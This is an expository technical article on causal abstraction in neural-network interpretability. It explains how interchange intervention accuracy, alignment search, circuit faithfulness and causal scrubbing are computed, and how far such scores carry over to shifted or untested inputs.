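# Causal abstractions of neural networks and the inputs on which they hold

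## How a causal abstraction is tested and scored

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe that computation as an algorithm a person can follow. In a causal abstraction, which is one exact form of such a description, a simple causal model and the network agree under matching interventions on their internal variables. To test this, a researcher copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the corresponding intervention. Each test covers only the inputs the researcher tried. What a match on those inputs implies about other inputs depends first on what the tests measure.

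The theory of causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern worked out when one causal model is an abstraction of a more detailed one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes an early version of the analysis, from 2020, that was applied to language networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the scores discussed below come from that line of work.

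### One interchange intervention, step by step

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from other variables. Short programs and neural networks both fit this description. In a network, each activation is a variable, and the weights determine the rules. An intervention overrides one variable's rule, sets the variable to a value the experimenter chooses, and recomputes everything downstream. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can do this cleanly to an economy or a brain, but that every variable in a network can be measured and controlled exactly.

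A toy network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, is small enough to work by hand. The task is Boolean conjunction: output True if both inputs are True, otherwise False. The high-level model, meaning the simple algorithm proposed as a description, has two internal variables. $V_1$ copies the first input, $V_2$ copies the second, and the output is "$V_1$ and $V_2$". The network codes True as 1 and False as 0 and has two hidden neurons:

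$$H_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.50\,x_2, \qquad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.$$

The network predicts True when $O$ is above zero. The output is 0.05 on (True, True) and −0.5, −0.45 and −1 on the other three inputs, so the network is correct on all four inputs.

An alignment map specifies which part of the activations carries each high-level variable. The proposed map assigns $V_1$ to $H_1$ and $V_2$ to $H_2$. An interchange intervention tests this map with a base input, which the network processes, and a source input, which supplies the replacement value. For example, the base could be (False, True), the source (True, False), and the variable to swap $V_1$.

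1. Run the network on the source and record $H_1$, which is 0.45.
2. Run the network on the base. Here $H_1$ is 0.05 and $H_2$ is 0.50.
3. Overwrite $H_1$ with 0.45, leave $H_2$ alone, and recompute the output: 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, so the network predicts False.
4. Make the matching swap in the high-level model. $V_1$ takes the value True from the source, $V_2$ keeps the value True from the base, and the output is True.

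The two disagree. If $H_1$ carried the first input and nothing else, the hybrid run would have looked to the network like (True, True).

### From single swaps to an accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's. For a set of inputs $X$, a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, a network $\mathcal{N}$, a variable $V$ and the activations $\Pi(V)$ that the alignment map assigns to it, the 2022 definition is

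$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big].$$

$\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $\kappa$ converts the network's raw output into an answer (here, "True if above zero"). The bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement.

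In the toy network, four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap there are 32 interventions. The network's output disagrees with the causal model's in six of them, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, even though the network has perfect accuracy. All six failures occur because each neuron's value also depends slightly on the other input. $H_1$ is 0.50 when both inputs are True but 0.45 when only the first is, and $H_2$ is 0.55 when both are True but 0.50 when only the second is. The network outputs True only if the two values sum to more than 1, which requires 0.50 + 0.55. An ordinary run on (True, True) always produces that pair, but a swap can instead produce 0.45 + 0.50, which is too low, or 0.45 + 0.55 or 0.50 + 0.50, which both equal 1 and give an output of exactly zero. Four of the six failures are these ties, and if a zero output counted as True, IIA would be 93.75%.

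Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce a training method that penalises disagreement after swaps. One update changes the weights slightly and raises IIA to 100% without changing the network's behaviour on the four inputs. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every possible input and still differ in IIA. Because accuracy measures only the output, IIA is needed to test whether the network's internal parts play the roles specified in the algorithm.

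An exact abstraction requires agreement on every pair. Large networks rarely reach that, and they have too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers sample pairs and report the proportion that agree (a confidence interval can cover the sampling error). The general theory of Geiger and colleagues makes the dependence on the sample explicit by defining IIA as an expected value under a probability distribution over interventions, which the tester chooses. If the distribution contains only swaps in which base and source are the same input, nothing changes inside the network and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. An average of 98% can also hide total failure on 2% of the swaps, and it doesn't show which swaps those are. An alternative from 2019, by Beckers and colleagues, uses the largest discrepancy over interventions instead of the average, so a single bad intervention is enough to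 produce a poor score.

### Learning the alignment map

The toy example assumed that each variable lives in its own neuron. When that assumption fails, as it often does, a low IIA may reflect a poor alignment map more than a wrong algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a second conjunction network, whose weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees before adding them. This network is also right on all four inputs. But if we copy the first neuron's value from source (True, True) into base (False, True), the algorithm outputs True and the network outputs False. Working through all 32 swaps with the published weights gives two failures, an IIA of 93.75%. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly the first input and the second exactly the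 second. When we swap those coordinates instead, the network's output always matches the algorithm's. The algorithm therefore describes the network correctly, but its variables correspond to directions that combine both neurons.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such a coordinate system by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks. Call the activations on the base $h_b$ and those on the source $h_s$. DAS multiplies both by a rotation matrix $R$, replaces the coordinates assigned to the high-level variable (the subspace $Y_1$) by the source's, keeps the base's remaining coordinates ($Y_0$), and rotates back:

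$$h' = R^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_1}(R\,h_s)\big).$$

The network then continues from $h'$ to an output. The training label is the high-level model's answer after the matching swap, which is known in advance because the high-level model is a few lines of code. The loss is the gap between the network's output and that label, and training changes only $R$. The experimenter picks the layer and the number of coordinates by hand. A rotation is the standard choice for $R$, though the definition works for any invertible map. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries with nonlinear components scored substantially better in the competition.

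DAS can achieve a much higher IIA than neuron-by-neuron alignment. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality, where the input is four objects and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes one equality for each pair and then compares the two results. For that algorithm, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the network's first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. An alternative algorithm, whose only internal variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near 0.5, which is chance. IIA also varied by layer. For the two-equalities algorithm, DAS reached at most 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third.

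Their other experiment shows that a perfect score does not establish what a subspace stores. It used BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one of the words. The subspace therefore stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. The two accounts fit the tested sentences about equally well, but they may differ for a new word, because storing a word's identity does not guarantee that later layers can compute what it entails.

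A learned alignment map also depends on the inputs used to find it. Those inputs form its fitting distribution, and inputs from any other distribution are shifted inputs. The IIA values in the DAS paper's tables come from the same data used to train the rotation. They show that a suitable rotation exists for those inputs, which is a weaker result than showing that the same rotation works on other inputs.

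### The choices behind a score

Five choices determine what an IIA measures: which inputs serve as bases, which serve as sources, how the tester pairs them, which variables the tester swaps, and whether the tester first drops the inputs that the network gets wrong. These choices don't alter the network, the algorithm or the alignment map, but they can change the IIA. To illustrate how much, each row below uses a different selection from the first conjunction network's 32 swaps.

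| Swaps included | Number | Agreeing | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, both variables | 32 | 26 | 81.25% |
| Base and source are the same input | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Source is always (False, False) | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| The algorithm's answer after the swap is False | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| The swap changes the algorithm's answer | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| The algorithm's answer after the swap is True | 8 | 2 | 25% |

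A conjunction is usually False, so a uniform average consists mostly of swaps on which agreement is easy. A network that always output False would score 75% on the full set, and 81.25% is only 6.25 points above that baseline. The last two rows are arguably a fairer summary of how well the neurons represent their variables.

Language tasks raise the same issues with many more inputs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". The first clause names two people, the second repeats one of them as the subject, and the right answer is the other one, the indirect object. The dataset comes from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A three-step algorithm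 solves the task by finding all the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The network studied was GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters.

The choice of source prompt for each base prompt affects what the test measures. If the source differs from the base only in that a random third name replaces one of the two, a component passes by helping the network prefer the right name to a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this case in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, to argue that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Their benchmark therefore fixes in advance which counterfactual goes with which prompt, so that methods are compared on the same swaps. It also includes a private IOI test set whose names and objects don't appear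 in the public training or test data.

Dropping the network's errors sounds like housekeeping, but it changes the question. If the high-level model always solves the task, then an input the network gets wrong, paired with itself, is a certain disagreement. Remove such inputs and IIA will tend to rise. It then measures whether the network follows the algorithm given that it succeeds, and carries no information about what happens when it fails. In the DAS experiments the networks were perfect on training and test data, so the issue did not come up. Mueller and colleagues ask that a model generally perform a task well, on the counterfactual inputs too, before anyone analyses its mechanism. How much a filter would remove depends on what counts as an error:

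- Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject on 99.3% of 100,000 IOI prompts. The average probability of the correct name was 49%.
- Mueller and colleagues, who had the model generate its most likely continuation, report an accuracy of 92% on their version of the dataset.
- *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model's failures on the task, reports 79.7%.

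These figures do not conflict, because both the prompts and the scoring differ. But filtering out one prompt in 150 leaves a very different dataset from filtering out one in five, and both datasets might be described as "IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly".

### Circuit faithfulness

Some interpretability researchers study which components a network needs for a task, a coarser question than whether a subspace carries a variable. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out the task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for IOI made of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Attention heads are the components that move information between word positions. Some heads in the circuit detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. These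 three groups correspond to the steps of the algorithm.

Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the full network's behaviour on a dataset remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. In the form that Mueller and colleagues adopt,

$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference between the network's scores for two answers, the one correct for the prompt and the one correct for its counterfactual. $m(\mathcal{N})$ is its value for the intact network, $m(\mathcal{C})$ its value when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ its value with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the network's score difference, and 0 means that it does no better than nothing. Wang and colleagues had compared circuit and network by subtraction, without the ratio. Either way the comparison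 is usually between averages over a dataset, so a circuit that overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the rest can come out as perfectly faithful.

Disabling a component also depends on the choice of dataset. Later components may rely on a component's usual output level, so setting it to zero can disrupt them, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead replaced the output with its average over a reference set of prompts, which keeps information that is constant across the set and removes information that varies. Every IOI prompt repeats one name, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved information about the repetition in components that were supposed to be disabled. To remove it, they averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names. A different reference set would have removed different information and could have given the same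 26 heads a different score.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a test that also copies activations between inputs but restricts which copies it allows. The researcher states a hypothesis as a small graph of meaningful quantities and specifies which node of the network corresponds to each. If the hypothesis is correct, many activations should be interchangeable. For example, if a node represents only whether the first number is greater than 3, its activation on an input whose first number is greater than 3 should be replaceable with its activation on any other such input. For nodes outside the hypothesis, an activation from any input should work.

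The procedure makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run. It draws a reference input from the dataset and works backwards from the output. For each parent node that the hypothesis includes, it draws a new input that agrees with the current one on that node's quantity, then repeats the step for that node's own parents. A node's excluded parents all get their activations from one random input. Since every replacement comes from the dataset, subject only to agreement at the node in question, the values feeding each node of the hypothesis keep the joint distribution they have on ordinary data. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should preserve average performance.

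The score is the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is its loss when the labels are randomly shuffled. Redwood Research tried it on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. Two partial versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84%, and the full version, which specified more of the mechanism and so allowed more replacements, recovered 72%. This makes it hard to compare scores for hypotheses that differ in detail. At the extreme, a hypothesis in which every node carries the entire input allows no replacements between distinct inputs, so it passes automatically. IIA differs because an interchange intervention may change the algorithm's answer, and the network's answer must then change to match.

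The choice of data matters at least as much here as it does for IIA. The procedure can only build tests from inputs in the dataset, so a hypothesis about a rare combination of properties goes untested if only one input has it. The dataset can also make an incomplete explanation appear to account for more of the network's performance than it does. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads that reduce the logit of the correct name in IOI prompts, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes. If a heuristic gives the right answer on every input in the dataset, components that counteract it only reduce performance, so leaving them out can inflate the explanation's score.

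Scrubbing also cannot separate two quantities that always coincide in the data. In every IOI prompt, the name that occurs twice is also the last name before the blank, so "remove the repeated name" and "remove the most recent name" sort the prompts in the same way and pass or fail together. The two rules would remove different names on a prompt such as "When John went to the store, John met Mary and gave a drink to", where the repeated name is John and the most recent is Mary.

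## What a score on one set of inputs implies about others: counterexamples and bounds

The ambiguity in the IOI prompts, where the repeated name is always the most recent one, also arises in a network small enough to list every case in a table. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses such a network, with five variables and two inputs, to argue that a causal abstraction can pass every test and still give a wrong account of how a network works.

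### An abstraction that names the wrong input

The network takes two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each either 0 or 1, and does nothing except copy:

$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3.$$

The output $X_5$ depends only on $X_1$. Suppose the only inputs considered are (0,0) and (1,1), so $X_1$ and $X_2$ always have the same value.

The high-level model is a chain in which $Y_2$ copies $Y_1$ and $Y_3$ copies $Y_2$. It describes the network correctly if the alignment map pairs $Y_1$ with $X_1$. The post instead pairs $Y_1$ with $X_2$, $Y_2$ with $X_3$ and $Y_3$ with $X_5$, so $X_2$ appears in the chain as the cause of the output.

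The test is a simple form of what Geiger and colleagues, in their general theory of causal abstraction, call an exact transformation:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

$\mathrm{Solve}$ returns the values of all variables under an intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the chain's, and $\omega$ gives the chain intervention that matches $i$. This comparison is stricter than IIA, which compares only outputs. In the puzzle, setting $Y_2$ to some value matches setting $X_3$ to that value. The first four rows below cover every case on the two permitted inputs, except interventions that set a variable to the value it already has.

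| Input | Intervention | Network, $X_1$ to $X_5$ | Translated: $X_2, X_3, X_5$ | Chain: $Y_1, Y_2, Y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0,0) | set $X_3$ and $Y_2$ to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | set $X_3$ and $Y_2$ to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

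The chain passes everywhere until the input (1,0) arrives. There it predicts an output of 0 and the network produces 1.

IIA behaves the same way. Copying $X_3$ from a source makes the network output the source's $X_1$, while the matching swap makes the chain output the source's $X_2$. The two outputs agree on all four pairs made from (0,0) and (1,1), so IIA is 100%. If we admit all four inputs, they agree only when the source has $X_1 = X_2$, which happens in 8 of the 16 pairs, and IIA drops to 50%. Because the base doesn't affect either output, a tester who used the new inputs as bases but drew sources only from (0,0) and (1,1) would still measure 100%.

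The post allows for the objection that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are separate variables, so a tester could set one and leave the other alone. It lets the reader treat the pair as a single variable with two possible values, and no intervention on that variable can change one of the pair without changing the other.

### Correct predictions and correct mechanisms

One can also object that the chain is fine if the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), since the two models agree on everything there. The post's author replies by distinguishing what an algorithm outputs (its extensional properties) from how it computes that output (its intensional properties). Interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its output, partly so that they can predict what it will output. If they find that a network adds its two inputs, they can predict its output on numbers nobody has tried, whereas if they believe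 the chain, they will predict the wrong output for (1,0).

A commenter proposed keeping the chain but restricting it to inputs where $X_1 = X_2$. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on almost all of their usual inputs but break on adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to cause errors. The commenter argued that an account of the typical case would still be useful, so explanations should be allowed a limited range if the researcher states it. The post's author accepted that the restriction would make the chain's predictions correct, but denied that it would make the chain a good mechanistic explanation, since even on (1,1) the output is 1 because $X_1$ is 1.

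The condition solves the practical problem for anyone who can write it down. That is easy in the puzzle, which has only two inputs, related in a way we know. For the IOI prompts, the condition would have to list every regularity of the 15 templates that the network might be using, such as "the repeated name is also the most recent name", including any that nobody has noticed. A researcher who could produce the full list would already know most of what the tests were supposed to reveal.

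Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, two of the main developers of the theory, treat the general issue most fully in a philosophical paper with Jacqueline Harding, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a change of coordinates. They note that the strict form of abstraction they rely on concerns only interventions that stay within what happens in the model on its input space. By that standard, the chain seems to qualify as an implementation. They find it hard to imagine what more anyone could ask of a causal explanation of one fixed input-output mapping.

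But they add that researchers are almost never in that position. A researcher sees a small sample of behaviour and wants to know about the rest, or what the system will do after further training, on a task that nobody has fully defined. For those purposes, they write, implementation "is not enough". Their example is a child who can judge whether two shapes match in the same way that two facial expressions do. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should be able to make the same judgement about arrows pointing up and down. If the child can't, we would conclude that their internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain. The same worry applies to DAS, they write, because it might find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it.

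Neither position justifies extending the chain to (1,0). They disagree about the tested inputs, where the post's author holds that the chain is already false, while Geiger, Harding and Icard could call it a true claim about implementation that explains little. The disagreement hardly matters for predicting behaviour on new inputs, because either way that requires evidence beyond the tests already passed.

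Adding inputs does not always expose a wrong mechanism, though, which counts in favour of the post's author. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input. Yet an alignment map can pick out a direction halfway between the idle neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman to one about a man can then change "is" to "are", as if gender determined the verb's number, although only the alignment map connects the gender neuron to the verb. They also found such features in trained models, using DAS with linear maps on syntactic agreement and two-digit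 addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary for a faithful account but not sufficient.

The set of interventions can be too narrow in the same way as the set of inputs. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with a single variable that takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability. The high-level model rewrites the value as two binary digits and treats them as independent coin flips. Under an established definition, this model is a valid abstraction if the only interventions are those that set the variable to one of its four values, each of which fixes both digits together. The model predicts that making the second digit 0 leaves the first digit a coin flip. But one way to make the second digit 0 is to set the variable to 1, which also makes the first digit 0.

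They argue more broadly that a causal model predicts nothing until someone specifies which actions in the world count as which interventions. If each model's interventions are defined only in terms of a lower-level model, no intervention is ever tied to an action. They make an exception for neural networks, where setting a neuron to a value is unambiguous. The doubts about causal abstraction in networks concern the mapping from neurons to high-level variables and the inputs on which researchers check it.

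### A twin for every abstraction

The comments under the LessWrong post also contain an argument that applies to every abstraction, including correct ones. Suppose that a high-level model is a valid abstraction of a network on a finite set of tested inputs, numbered 1 to $n$. Let $F$ be the rule by which the network computes its output. The post's author defines a second network with the rule

$$F^{+}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } x \le n, \\ c & \text{if } x \ge n+1, \end{cases}$$

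where $c$ is any output that differs, after translation, from the high-level model's answer for input $n+1$. The twin agrees with the original on everything tested and contradicts the high-level model on the next input. If the network has internal variables, swaps among the tested inputs come out the same too, because the switch responds to the base input and every tested base has a number of at most $n$.

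A commenter had suggested a variant in which each input carries an extra label. The twin ignores labels up to $n$ and adds 1 to all its values when the label is higher. In both versions, the abstraction holds on the original inputs but fails when one particular input is added.

A switch of this kind can be a very ordinary piece of network. Take the five-variable network again, this time with the correct alignment map, in which $Y_1$ stands for $X_1$. That abstraction holds on all four inputs. Now change the output rule to

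$$X_5 = X_3 - \max(0,\; X_1 - X_2).$$

A single neuron of the most common type computes the added term. Its value is 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 on (1,0), where the original network outputs 1 and the twin outputs 0. A researcher restricted to the two matching inputs could record every output, activation and swap result, and the extra neuron would always be 0. To tell the two networks apart, the researcher would have to read the weights or try a new input.

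According to the post, this is unsurprising, because there was no reason to expect an abstraction to guarantee generalisation without further assumptions. A finite test set never determines what a function does on other inputs, and ordinary accuracy has the same limitation. The twin shows that a perfect IIA is logically compatible with any behaviour on an untested input, even though IIA measures the inside of the network and people expect knowledge of a mechanism to carry over to new cases. The twin does not show how often training produces such a switch.

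### One site, many scores

Most shifts are milder than the arrival of an input that nobody has seen. Often the same kinds of input occur before and after, and only their frequencies change. A logic task shows what that alone can do to a score. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a network to compute

$$y = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3,$$

where each of $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ is true or false depending on whether certain symbols in the input match. The output is true if $o_3$ is true, or if both of the others are.

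Suppose that a site in the network (some neuron or direction) carries $o_3$ and nothing else, and that a researcher's alignment map wrongly assigns the output variable $y$ to it. Write $c$ for "$o_1$ and $o_2$". Let $q$ be the probability that $c$ is true and $r$ the probability that $o_3$ is true, with the two independent of each other. The tester draws base and source independently, and the network is right on every input. The IIA then follows from the definition:

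1. After the swap, the network combines the base's $c$ with the source's $o_3$, so it outputs "$c_{\text{base}}$ or $o_{3,\text{source}}$".
2. In the high-level model, the swapped variable is the output itself, so the answer is simply the source's output, "$c_{\text{source}}$ or $o_{3,\text{source}}$".
3. If the source's $o_3$ is true, both are true and they agree.
4. If it is false, which has probability $1-r$, they disagree exactly when $c$ differs between base and source. That has probability $2q(1-q)$.

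Therefore

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 1 - 2(1-r)\,q(1-q).$$

| $q$ | IIA at $r = 0.1$ | IIA at $r = 0.5$ | IIA at $r = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.3% | 81.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.9 | 83.8% | 91.0% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The network, the site and the wrong alignment map are the same in every cell. If $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are each true half the time, then $q$ is 0.25 and $r$ is 0.5. The formula then gives 0.8125, close to the roughly 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured at one site in their network.

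The scores at the two ends are perfect for different reasons. When $q$ is 0, the output always equals $o_3$, so the site does carry the output on those inputs. When $q$ is 1, the output is always true and no swap can change it, so the site has no influence. Any other site that left the output alone would also score 100%. A researcher who saw only the two scores could not tell these cases apart.

High scores in the middle of the table can mislead too. At $q = 0.9$ and $r = 0.5$, IIA is 91%, but always answering "true" would score 95%. A shift in the inputs can also raise a score instead of lowering it. An abstraction that scores 75% at $q = 0.5$ will score 100% on inputs where $c$ never holds, even though the alignment map is no better.

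Perfect IIA on each of two datasets also does not guarantee perfect IIA on their union. Suppose $c$ is false for every input in one dataset and true for every input in the other. IIA is then 100% on each. If we pool them in equal parts with $r = 0.5$, then $q$ becomes 0.5 and IIA drops to 75%. Half the pairs now take their base from one dataset and their source from the other, which never happens when each dataset is tested separately, and only half of these mixed pairs agree. Ordinary accuracy cannot drop this way, because a network that is right on every input in two datasets is right on every input in their union.

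### How far a score can fall within the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. As long as the shifted inputs stay inside the support of the fitting distribution, a score does limit how bad things can get. Let $P$ be the fitting distribution and $Q$ the shifted one, and let $e(b,s)$ be 1 if the swap from source $s$ into base $b$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. The error is the probability of failure, $\varepsilon = 1 - \mathrm{IIA}$. Suppose that no input is more than $w$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$. If the tester draws base and source independently in both cases, then

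$$\varepsilon_Q = \sum_{b,s} Q(b)\,Q(s)\,e(b,s) \;\le\; \sum_{b,s} wP(b)\cdot wP(s)\,e(b,s) = w^2\,\varepsilon_P.$$

The factor is squared because each swap uses two inputs, and both may have become more common. If only the sources shift and the bases still come from $P$, the factor is $w$. For a measured IIA of 98%, ignoring sampling error, the guarantees are as follows.

| Largest density ratio $w$ | Lowest possible IIA, both shift | Lowest possible IIA, only sources shift |
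|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 92% | 96% |
| 3 | 82% | 94% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 8 | no guarantee | 84% |

A ratio of 8 is not an extreme shift. Even a subset of the original dataset can have a large $w$, because a subset that makes up a share $p$ of the data has $w = 1/p$. If the 15 IOI templates are equally common, a single template has $w = 15$ and $w^2 = 225$, so the bound guarantees nothing about that template unless the overall error is below 0.44%.

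The bound is often loose. In the logic task with $r = 0.5$, moving $q$ from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the frequency of inputs where $c$ holds, so $w$ is 2 and the bound allows the error to rise from 18.75% to 75%, but it rises only to 25%. But no general formula in $w$ alone can improve on $w^2$, because some patterns of failure increase the error by exactly that factor. Suppose swaps fail only when base and source both belong to a group that makes up 2% of the inputs. The error is then 0.02 squared, or 0.04%. If the group becomes ten times as common, the error is 0.2 squared, or 4%, which is a hundred times as large.

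A different pattern shows what can hide in a score that most people would call good. Suppose that every swap involving a particular 1% of the inputs fails, whether the input serves as base or as source, and every other swap succeeds. A pair avoids the bad inputs with probability $0.99^2$, so

$$\mathrm{IIA} = 0.99^2 = 98.01\%.$$

If the network answers the bad inputs correctly, pairing one with itself will succeed, but such pairs are too rare in a large dataset to matter. IIA is 81% on new data in which 10% of the inputs are bad, 25% when half are bad, and close to zero when all are bad. The abstraction provides no information about how the network handles the bad inputs, yet they lowered the average IIA on the original data by less than two points.

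If a swap fails only when both of its inputs belong to the bad group, the group can be much larger. An IIA of 98% is then consistent with a group containing 14% of all inputs, since 0.14 squared is about 0.02. The abstraction would almost never hold when tested within that group. But an IIA of 98% does ensure that no more than 4% of bases fail on half or more of their swaps.

All these figures assume that the two prompts in a pair are drawn independently. Many tests use matched pairs instead, such as a prompt and a copy of it with one name changed. The relevant support is then a set of pairs, and two prompts can each appear many times without ever appearing together. For matched pairs, the error grows by at most a factor equal to the largest ratio of a pair's new probability to its old one. If the new test includes a pair that the old one never did, that ratio is infinite, even if both prompts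 appeared in the old test.

### Outside the support

If $Q$ gives some probability to inputs that $P$ never produces, $w$ is infinite and the bound doesn't constrain the network's behaviour on them. The twin construction shows that no better bound is possible, because for any score on the tested inputs there is a network with that score and any behaviour on the others. In the logic task, a researcher who fits at $q = 0$ measures 100%, but the score can then be anywhere from 100% down to 55% in the table above, depending on the later values of $q$ and $r$.

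Jørgensen and colleagues make the corresponding point about causal models in general. In one of their examples, a variable $X$ is always 0 in the observed data, and $Y$ is then 1 with probability 0.4. In the model, $Y$ would be 1 with probability 0.6 if $X$ were 1. Changing the 0.6 to any other value would not change the distribution of the data, so the observations provide no evidence for or against that number.

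If only part of the new data falls outside the support, a partial guarantee survives. Let a share $u$ of the new inputs be outside and let the rest be distributed as before. Both members of a pair come from inside with probability $(1-u)^2$, and the old score applies to those pairs only, so

$$\mathrm{IIA}_Q \ge (1-u)^2\,\mathrm{IIA}_P.$$

A researcher who drops the network's errors before testing is in this situation, because the errors are no longer in the support. Suppose an abstraction scores 98% on the IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly. If the model is right on 92% of prompts, as Mueller and colleagues found, the abstraction is guaranteed to score at least 83% on the unfiltered prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, which would lower the guarantee to 62%.

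Text makes the problem worse, because almost any change puts an input outside the support. A prompt with a name that was not on the list used for fitting has probability zero under the fitting distribution, and so does a prompt from the fitting set with an extra comma. We would usually expect an abstraction to still hold after adding the comma, which is reasonable, but that expectation comes from other beliefs about the network and not from the score.

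The simplest such belief limits the form of the function that the network can compute. Suppose we know that the output in the five-variable puzzle is linear, $X_5 = \alpha X_1 + \beta X_2 + \gamma$. The tests on (0,0) and (1,1) show that $\gamma = 0$ and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, but not how much the output depends on $X_1$ and how much on $X_2$. A third test, on (1,0), gives $\alpha$, which determines the output on (0,1) without another test. The twin with the extra neuron is impossible under this assumption because its output rule is nonlinear. But large networks contain many such nonlinearities, so for them a researcher would need a weaker restriction that still rules out hidden switches.

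Another possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that the network's score after a swap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance that the base or the source moves. If the score on a tested pair is $m$ away from the point where the network's answer would flip, that answer stays the same for all pairs within a total distance of $m/L$. Wherever the algorithm's answer also stays the same, the two agree or disagree just as they did on the tested pair. This assumption suits images or sensor readings better than text, where replacing one name with another is a jump and there may be no tested prompt nearby.

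A symmetry in the network would let a score carry over across jumps between inputs, such as a change of names. If someone could show from the weights that a network treats all names alike, so that exchanging two names throughout a prompt only exchanges them in the answer, then a test with one set of names would apply to every other set. But language models learn a separate vector for each word, so an exact symmetry of this sort is unlikely, and an approximate one needs its own evidence.

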